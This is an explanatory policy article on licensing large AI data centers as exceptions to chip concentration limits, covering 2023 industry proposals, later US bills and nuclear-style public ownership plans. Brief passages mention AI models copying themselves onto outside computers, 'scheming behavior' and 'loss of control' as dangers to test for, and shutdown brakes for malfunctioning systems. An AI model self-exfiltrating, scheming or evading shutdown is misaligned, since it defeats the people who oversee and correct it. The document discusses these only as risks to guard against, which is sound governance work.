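# Licensed data centers as the exception to limits on AI chip concentration

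## Chip concentration limits and why they need an exception

A concentration limit on AI chips bars anyone from gathering more than a set number of them in one place or network without permission. Several proposals to restrict AI development rest on such a limit, usually with an exception that lets a data center exceed it if the data center holds a license, follows the license's conditions and admits inspectors. Such a site is a licensed facility (some drafts say "monitored facility"), and the company or public body that holds the license is the licensee. No country runs a regime like this for data centers on its own territory. The full arrangement exists only in policy papers and draft treaties, although governments have tried related measures, mostly export rules and reporting duties.

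### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the bulk arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware.

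One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A figure in FLOP is a total number of operations, while a figure in FLOP/s is the number performed per second. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an H100 has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, so it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day at that rate. Figures half as large for the same chip usually refer to 16-bit numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed.

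AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the speeds on manufacturers' data sheets, which can differ from real performance.

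A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips, used 300 megawatts of power and contained $7 billion of hardware. Epoch AI, by contrast, defines a data center by location and ownership, counting buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Anyone writing a concentration limit therefore has to specify whether it counts chips by place, by network or by both.

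Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. For example, training a translation model involves feeding it a large amount of text and adjusting the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model, until its translations are accurate. When someone later pastes in a letter, the model uses inference to translate it, and its numbers don't change. The same chips can do both, which causes much of the difficulty in designing a license.

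### Why limit where chips gather

Grok 4, an xAI model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the largest total in Epoch AI's list of key findings. Data on closed models released since early 2025 is thin, so larger runs have probably happened. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to do the same training, and a hundred H100s would need 80 years. Real training runs are slower, so both figures are too low. A concentration limit caps only the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, and people below it can compute for as long as they like. It works because training a model this large below the limit would take too long to be practical.

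The speed of the links between chips matters as well as the number of chips, because training spreads one job across the whole cluster and the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. With ordinary training methods, a thousand unconnected clusters of 100 chips each cannot replace one cluster of 100,000.

AI chips would be easier for a government to track because only a few companies dominate their supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the specialized memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for etching circuits onto silicon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of its draft treaty on superintelligent AI relies on this small number of suppliers. MIRI, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods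 to end in catastrophe, argues for controlling hardware because software is much harder to monitor.

The chokepoints restrict the flow of chips but don't stop it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Capable models may also come to depend less on large clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, points out that better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model requires, and that new training methods tolerate slow connections, which lets scattered chips work together. Either trend would force regulators to lower the limit over time, and a lower limit is harder to police.

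Proposals differ widely on where to set the concentration limit. MIRI's draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten find that undeclared sites already become much harder to detect below about 10,000.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and report that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of them. Both figures are dated. The first describes roughly the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since installation takes months. The five largest chip designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips, so the choice of unit matters little for this stock. The 15% matches the launch of Epoch AI's catalogue of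 large sites, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American data centers with 2.5 million of about 15 million H100-equivalents.

The catalogue has since grown to 99 sites. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is very wide because the total is so uncertain. Still, outsiders working mostly from satellite images, building permits and company statements can now locate roughly half of the world's AI computing, and a government with the power to demand records should be able to locate more.

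The total stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by a factor of two to three in 2026. Extrapolating from that, between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents would have been sold by the end of 2026. The largest single sites are growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in August 2024 held about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. In late November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, in Memphis, with 1.475 million.

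Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Of the 20.2 million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million that Epoch AI could trace to a named owner and 1.12 million that it could attribute only to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, and a concentration limit would have to cover these chips as well.

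### What a bare limit would switch off

A ban on clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, with no exceptions, would end the training of frontier models, as intended. Colossus 2 is nearly 1,500 times that size. But the ban would also shut down the data centers that answer chatbot users' questions, because those services run on very large fleets too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together. The ban would also disrupt many services other than chatbots. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at that date. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers and to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements at Google and Meta.

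Companies could in principle run their services from many small sites, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training does. But at 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, 20 million would need 20,000 sites. The companies would have to abandon their existing buildings, and inspectors would have to watch every new site, any of which could be secretly linked to its neighbors.

Licensing some large sites avoids this, and it helps regulators as well as industry because chips in one place are easier to supervise. MIRI's draft requires monitored facilities to be few enough and accessible enough for inspectors to cover them, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that the operator of a centralized facility can cut power to every chip from a single point. But a licensed facility is also the kind of connected cluster the limit was meant to prevent, and only the license conditions prevent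 it from being used for a forbidden training run. The amount of safety lost through the exception therefore depends on how well those conditions hold.

### Registration, reporting, licensing and public ownership

Proposals for overseeing large data centers take four legal forms. These give a government very different powers over, for example, a company that has just finished a site with 100,000 AI chips.

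Under registration, the company records the site in an official register, stating who owns it, where it is and how many chips it holds, and can then switch it on. A reporting duty goes further by requiring the company to tell an authority what it does there, perhaps every quarter or before any training run above a certain size, but the company need not wait for an answer. Under licensing, the company must keep the chips off, or at least stay below the limit, until the authority agrees. The authority can attach conditions to the license and later revoke it, after which the facility may not operate its AI chips above the limit. Under public ownership, a state or an international body owns the site, so there is no private owner to license, and companies at most rent time on it.

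A government can combine registration, reporting and licensing. A licensing authority needs a register to tell which sites lack a license, and it will want reports from the sites that have one. Licensing adds the power to refuse permission in advance. A government that relies only on registration and reporting can punish a company for a false entry, but it has no ground to stop the company from training whatever it likes at a correctly declared site.

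The weaker forms are more popular. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven, reports on the use of computing in five, and licenses for developers or users in two. Their categories do not include public ownership. MIRI's draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve any training run above a set size, which amounts to licensing, although MIRI calls it monitoring.

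### What a license has to settle

It is not obvious who should hold the license, because a data center's owner and its users can be different companies. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI also lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor among its users. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. Licensing only the owner would put the duties on a landlord who may know little about the tenant's work. If the tenant holds the license instead, someone still has to be responsible for the building, the power supply and the locks. Outsiders often cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because the companies keep their rental agreements secret.

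Renting raises the further problem of how much computing any one customer may use. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of the first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector at any one of these facilities would see only part of the computing the company uses. A licensing regime would therefore need a per-customer cap on the computing a cloud provider may supply, and some way to add up what a customer rents from several providers. It would also need know-your-customer checks, like those used in banking, to prevent one buyer from renting under several names.

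The license must also say what counts as permitted use. A rule that allows inference but restricts training is hard to apply, because the same chips do both and a developer may adjust a finished model a little every week. Most designs have the licensee describe its computing jobs, called declared workloads, to inspectors, who then check the descriptions. Under MIRI's draft, a facility has to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. That makes the choice of inspector matter a great deal. A national agency, an international body and a rival government would each want different access, and companies would trust them with their secrets to very different degrees.

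The last issue is how to respond to a breach. For a confirmed violation, MIRI lists extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions, with military action against a facility as the extreme case. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify a response because they consider only technical feasibility. The financial cost will put pressure on whoever has to choose the response. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Colossus 2 draws about 1.25 gigawatts, so a regulator who revoked its license would idle a data center worth about $47 billion and halt several companies' services.

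## 2023: the first industry proposals to license data centers

In May 2023 two companies asked the US government to license the most advanced AI, including their own. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a licensing agency in Senate testimony on May 16. Nine days later Microsoft, which backed OpenAI and ran its models, endorsed the idea and proposed a separate license for data centers, which Microsoft itself would have needed. Neither company proposed limiting the concentration of AI chips, but Microsoft's plan was an early version of the rule that only approved sites may do certain kinds of AI work.

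### Altman's licensing agency

According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and withdraw licenses for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license, and asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Altman agreed that it should. The idea therefore included revocation from the start, but Altman meant licenses for developers to work on models, not for data centers to operate.

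The agency would need a rule for deciding who needs a license. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest test was the amount of computing that goes into a model, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a test based on what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability test tracks the danger more closely, but a developer may not discover such an ability until the model is trained, when it is too late to require a license for the training. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the more powerful systems he expected, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

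IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as those that affect elections, and to rely on existing regulators to avoid delaying action on present harms. But she acknowledged that some AI tools might need a license.

### Microsoft's two licenses

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published on May 25, 2023, proposed one license for developing or deploying "highly capable" models and another for operating the data centers they use. A new government agency would run the system. Microsoft argued that enforcing the model license would in practice require rules for data centers too. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can easily send them to another country. Data centers are much harder to move, and Microsoft called them an effective control point.

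Microsoft's blueprint gave the example of a site near Des Moines, Iowa, that the company had built exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. Today's facilities are far larger. Colossus 2, for example, is more than a hundred times the size of the Iowa site.

To get a model license, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The regulator would check progress at several points. Microsoft expected to begin with a threshold based on training computation and later replace it with one based on capabilities, which is close to what Altman had told Ossoff.

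The operator of a data center would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft did not define safety architecture any further. Once licensed, the operator would have continuing duties:

- It would protect models from theft and attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.
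- In sensitive cases it would carry out know-your-customer checks on the people using a model. It might also have to report computing use that looked like a large training run.
- It would help enforce export controls as they changed.
- For AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, it would keep its own means of intervening.

The reporting duty would let a regulator find undeclared training runs. Suppose a customer rents several thousand connected AI chips and runs them for two months. The operator may not know what the customer is training, but it can see how much computing the job uses. It reports this, and the regulator checks whether the customer has a model license. Microsoft offered this only as one possible approach and gave no figure for how much use should trigger a report.

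Microsoft explained the critical infrastructure duty by comparing AI systems to elevators. Elisha Otis won over a nervous public in the 1850s by having his own elevator's cable cut and letting a safety brake catch the car. Similarly, an AI system that runs a city's water supply would have a brake in its software to detect unintended behavior and disengage the system. Microsoft wanted such systems to run only on licensed infrastructure so that the data center operator could step in separately if that brake failed. The operator would be responsible for stopping a malfunctioning system as well as for keeping intruders out.

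### "Know the cloud"

In addition to customer checks by the operator, Microsoft proposed that a developer must "know the cloud", meaning that it may build and run its most powerful models only in licensed data centers. Without this duty, a developer that disliked the operator's conditions could rent from an unlicensed site. Under the proposal, the developer has to confirm that the data center has a license, and the operator's customer checks help the regulator confirm that the developer has its own license.

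Microsoft's plan allowed a developer to build or operate its own data center instead of renting, provided the site met the same standards. Companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure could do the same.

Microsoft's plan differs from a concentration limit mainly in that it requires a licensed site based on the model rather than the number of chips. A company could gather 100,000 AI chips to choose advertisements or simulate the climate without a license. The regulator would have no inspector at the site, where the company could start training a frontier model at any time. A small company that ran one copy of a highly capable model on a few dozen chips would need a licensed site. A concentration limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would apply to the first company but not the second.

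Microsoft's blueprint is vague in places that matter for enforcement. One passage applies the data center license to sites used for "testing or deployment", while a chart elsewhere also includes training. Microsoft did not specify who would inspect the sites or what would happen to an operator that broke the license conditions. It described the plan as early ideas and promised to help governments set the threshold, write the requirements and enforce them.

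### The academic case for licensing

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing that year. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it, according to a note in the paper.

The proposals start from three problems with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and a model can spread quickly if someone steals, leaks or publishes it. The argument for requiring permission first is that regulators ordinarily fine a company after it breaks a rule, which is too late if the harm is large and nobody can recall the model.

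Anderljung and colleagues argue that requiring a license before a model's wide release, as with medicines, may not be enough. Someone could steal the model before then, and the developer might already be using it internally or never intend to release it. They therefore suggest a possible second license for development, which would require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

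They admit that licenses at the development stage are less common, but give two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for testing. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, assess security risks and submit to inspections. The pathogen program is the closer match to a licensed data center, since it controls the possession of something dangerous and lets inspectors see where it is kept. The paper proposes licenses for developing and deploying models, not for data centers, and a footnote adds that a government could license either the activity or the organization doing it.

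Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than Microsoft. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that licensing would be justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, methods for testing models and expert staff, since no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed yet. An agency issuing licenses in 2023 could have required models to be safe, but it would have had no agreed way to measure whether they were.

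### Would licensing entrench the companies that proposed it?

Altman's proposal immediately drew disdain from some people and applause from other AI experts (BigDATAwire, 2023). One reason for suspicion is that strict rules can benefit leading companies, which can afford to comply when newcomers can't.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, warned the senators of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. He feared that rules would be too burdensome for all but big companies and would not really improve safety. Marcus still supported a new agency and a safety review before wide release, so his concern was how licensing would be designed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, also worried that rules could help large companies grow and exclude competitors. He added that an agency without enough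 money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' own scientists.

Altman accepted part of this. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, without slowing down startups, open-source projects or independent researchers. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman saw some benefit in having only a few leading developers, because the government would have fewer to watch. The same argument is made for putting chips in a small number of licensed facilities, and in both cases easier supervision comes with more concentrated power over the technology.

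Microsoft stood to benefit from the data center license because it already owned large, well-guarded facilities and rented them out. It answered that developers could choose among several vendors or qualify their own sites. In a statement on competition in AI, Microsoft (2024) listed five large American cloud providers including itself, four from China, and smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and OVH. But the list doesn't show how many of them could meet the license conditions, or at what price.

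The blueprint doesn't estimate the cost of compliance, so the best available test is to compare plausible compliance costs with the cost of the site. As a rough guide to scale, Microsoft planned to spend £2.5 billion over three years on UK data centers and bring in more than 20,000 advanced AI chips, according to ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"*. That is at most £125,000 per chip, although the money may also pay for things other than AI.

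Suppose that guards, secure hardware, audits and specialist staff cost £50 million per site, a figure invented for illustration. They would add 2% to the cost of the UK program if one site held all of it. At the same price per chip, a site with 500 chips would cost about £62 million to build, so compliance would raise the cost by 80%. Some security costs fall with the size of the building, but others, such as a round-the-clock security team, fall much less.

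Microsoft's answer therefore works fairly well for very large sites, where the price of chips and buildings has already excluded nearly everyone. It works badly for small operators, whom Microsoft's plan also covers because the license requirement depends on the model rather than the size of the site. A limit on chip concentration avoids much of this problem if it is high enough, because small sites then need no license. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents is too low to help much.

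Renting would spare a startup the cost of qualifying its own site but would leave it dependent on its competitors, because most of the five companies that hold the bulk of the world's AI computing also develop AI models. An operator required to report large training runs would learn something about a rival's plans before the regulator did. This conflict of interest exists without licensing, but requiring every advanced developer to use a licensed site would make it harder to avoid. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. Subsidies would reduce the cost of qualifying, but startups that rent would still depend on competitors.

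### From licenses to testing

The Northlines, a regional news site, reported that Microsoft repeated the proposal for licensed AI data centers in a later blueprint for India. The idea lost support in Washington. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, alongside Microsoft's president Brad Smith, he urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake". Fortune (2025) found his testimony very different from the one he gave two years earlier.

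The bills that followed mostly dealt with testing models. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing together, proposed a federal evaluation program in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up standardized tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control, a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon, and "scheming behavior". The bill would cover models above a set amount of training computation, the criterion that Altman had called the easiest. The tests are meant to produce evidence that Congress could use to write stricter rules later.

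In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new frontier model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues soon complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

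Warner had already introduced a mandatory alternative, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, on July 21. It would require a company to enter a frontier model in a registry and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The bill defines frontier models by capability, as Altman had preferred in 2023, and a new board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests for applying that definition.

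The bill does not require the government's approval to release a model. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, promises mandatory testing before release, but the bill itself only makes access mandatory. King & Spalding point out that a company could release its model after 21 days even if the NSA had not finished testing. If the NSA found a danger, it would send guidance, which the company could ignore. The agency Altman proposed could have refused a license at that point.

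A company that withholds access would face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. A year at the minimum rate comes to $36.5 million, less than 0.1% of what Colossus 2 cost to build. The company would first have seven days to avoid the case by withdrawing the model and providing access. The bill therefore pressures companies to take an unexamined model off the market, but a company that had complied could keep selling a model the NSA considered dangerous.

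A separate bill in Warner's package covers data centers, and it shows how far the debate had moved from Microsoft's blueprint. The bill would require sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use, their backup generators and some details of land use. At the original Colossus's ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would run about 17,000 AI chips, so the threshold would cover sites much smaller than the largest clusters. But operators would not have to report how many AI chips they had, who used them or whether anyone was training a model.

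King & Spalding thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass Warner's two bills in their existing form before the session ended. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no cosponsors for the model bill. A bipartisan House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

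It is unclear whether Microsoft or OpenAI would still support a licensing agency. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft monitors its own most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and investigates further if they appear. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which registers and supervises American stockbrokers and can expel them. A body with the same powers could in effect license AI developers. The industry would then run the licensing system itself, whereas in 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI had asked the government to do it.

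## From 1946 to 2025: public or international ownership of the large facilities

A stricter alternative to licensing would bar private companies from running the largest AI clusters and have a public or international body run them instead. This approach is modeled on a 1946 American plan for controlling nuclear energy, which was based on the belief that inspectors could not keep a dangerous plant safe if its operator had strong reasons to cheat. If the same is true of AI, a license backed by inspections is too weak.

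### The 1946 plan for nuclear energy

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. Their report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March.

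Most early proposals combined a treaty against atomic weapons with international inspectors to enforce it. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began with that idea and unanimously rejected it, mainly because a country does much the same work whether it wants electricity or bombs. It could run a uranium plant legally for years, and only its promise would stop it from using the product in weapons.

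The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank, track where scientists worked, and see industrial secrets. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. An agency that did no research would also fall behind, and its inspectors could not recognize a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Rivalry made inspection harder still, because a country that suspected its neighbor of cheating had a reason to start a secret program too.

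Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry: uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. If only the Authority may mine uranium, then anyone else's mine is a violation, and an inspector who finds one does not have to prove what the ore is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light".

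Countries and companies could still do the safer work under license, with minimal inspection, including medical research with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. The power stations would use "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had made unsuitable for bombs. A country could reverse this only by building a complex plant. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one such station into a few weapons, which would give other countries time to react. They expected about half of all nuclear power to be open to private or national operators. The Authority would own only the activities that an operator could quickly turn to making weapons, and would license the rest.

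The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He had added penalties for violators and specified that no member of the Security Council could veto them, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a plant that enriched uranium for the American bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposal to ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, which only the United States had at the time.

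On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that this was not enough to adopt the proposals, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Shils writes in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviets rejected a second majority report in September 1947.

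Besides the dispute over the veto, the timetable was an obstacle. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the Authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the plan began. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to give up control of its uranium while the United States still had a nuclear arsenal.

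Soviet delegates also objected to international ownership. In a later UN debate, Andrei Vyshinsky argued that it denied the sovereignty of states, that the agency could paralyze a country's economic development, and that the United States would dominate the agency through a dependable majority of votes. Inspectors can also be intrusive, but an agency that owns a country's nuclear plants has much more power over that country. International ownership may be easier to enforce than inspection, but a rival government has to concede more before it can begin. The Authority was never created, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

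### One consortium for advanced AI

The closest AI equivalent is a proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train advanced models anywhere in the world. Member countries would ban everyone else from training runs above a set amount of computation, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP.

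That threshold is very low by today's standards, since Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. A hundred H100s could reach it in about two months at full theoretical speed, so the ban would affect even companies with far less hardware than the owners of the largest clusters.

MAGIC would have its own computing at one very secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with sensitive systems cut off from outside networks. Vetted researchers from member countries would use it, and in some versions of the proposal outsiders could use additional computing remotely. Companies elsewhere could keep their chips, and narrow systems such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection would stay legal. All member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, even those without access to the research.

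To enforce the ban, governments would order cloud providers to refuse training runs above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring because the providers already track the size of training runs. But a company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to stop it. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of chips and restrict exports to countries that do not join or that break the rules.

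The exclusive right is meant to remove the pressure to race. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs that it could prove safe, and would stop if it couldn't prove their safety. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends the consortium, argues that a global cap on computing would let its researchers work without being forced to race. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single institution might slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

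### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could build on one another. The first is national regulation, under which developers notify the government of large training runs and might eventually need its approval. A company that refused oversight could not gather the chips for such a run. This arrangement is very close to a concentration limit with licensed exceptions.

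The second institution is an international agency to monitor the national systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The third is a chip agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that would bar exports of the most advanced chips to countries without a certified regulatory system. Companies could own large clusters under all three.

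The fourth is a partnership between the United States, allied governments and leading AI companies. It would buy the newest chips and train frontier models on them in clusters in the United States, which American security agencies would protect. Allies and companies would contribute money and expertise, but Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. People in member countries could use the models online, directly from the partnership or through licensed companies and public agencies that received copies. The partnership could sell its old chips to these licensees once it moved to a newer generation.

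Belfield would not ban private frontier training. Chipmakers would give the partnership priority for their best chips, and eventually perhaps sell them only to it. Companies outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on existing ones. If the world's stock of AI computing doubles or triples in a year, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, a partnership that bought all the chips sold that year would have between half and two-thirds of the total without taking over any existing site.

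Belfield argues, in part, that costs will exceed what private companies can pay. He estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. So far, companies have been able to pay for sites such as Colossus 2. The argument for sharing costs is stronger for allied countries, few of which could pay for such a site alone.

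Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### ControlAI's joint facility

ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan begins with national measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between countries from undoing those measures. In the last phase, researchers would develop the science needed for powerful AI that people can control. The plan includes a joint research body called GUARD, but the plan's summary does not specify who would own GUARD's chips or who could use them.

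People also disagree about how much AI would stay legal elsewhere. One rule would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. ControlAI said the rule would affect only a very small part of AI activity, because it covers systems found by mathematical optimization and exempts software that people write themselves. A reader replied that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, comes from such optimization. Another reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions like an ordinary company to make the plan more attractive to industry. That might help pay for the chips, but it would bring back the commercial pressure that public ownership is supposed to remove.

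### Would a public owner be easier to trust?

A private operator has a financial reason to break its license, since an undeclared training run could produce a valuable model and every idle hour costs money. It may be slow to shut down a dangerous system for the same reason. One reader of *A Narrow Path* therefore wanted the regulator to control the off switch, with companies free to sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. A public body with no shareholders would have less reason to delay a shutdown.

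But governments have their own reasons to cheat. The consultants of 1946 worried mainly about governments, and the US government already owned the American bomb plants. Moving a data center from a company to a national government could replace commercial rivalry with military rivalry, and Belfield rates a national project worse than a private one on peacefulness and the risk of misuse. International ownership is a better answer to this objection, provided the main rivals take part. Belfield's partnership would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. It might reduce competition among American companies, but China would still have a reason to build its own facilities.

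The inspection argument is harder to apply to AI than to uranium. An unauthorized uranium mine would have been a clear warning because only the international authority could lawfully run one. MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced training but not on large clusters, so a company could still own 100,000 AI chips for other purposes, and inspectors would have to work out whether it was secretly training a model. Banning all large private clusters would restore the clear warning. But the public body would then have to run chatbots, cloud services and recommender systems for much of the world, or those services would have to move to many small sites.

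The 1946 plan avoided this problem with denatured fuel, which let private operators run power stations without having material ready for a bomb. AI chips have no equivalent today, since the same chips do both inference and training. The closest equivalent in Belfield's paper is a chip that starts a training job only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. He expects this to need years of research. A reliable version would also make licensed private facilities safer, and so weaken the case for public ownership.

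### The cost of buying out the owners

Closing a public site would be simpler in one respect, because the government would have no private owner to compensate. It would instead have to deal with the owners at the start. Barnard and colleagues recognized that countries and individuals would want payment for their uranium reserves, but did not settle how much to pay. This problem is much larger for AI because private companies already own most of the chips.

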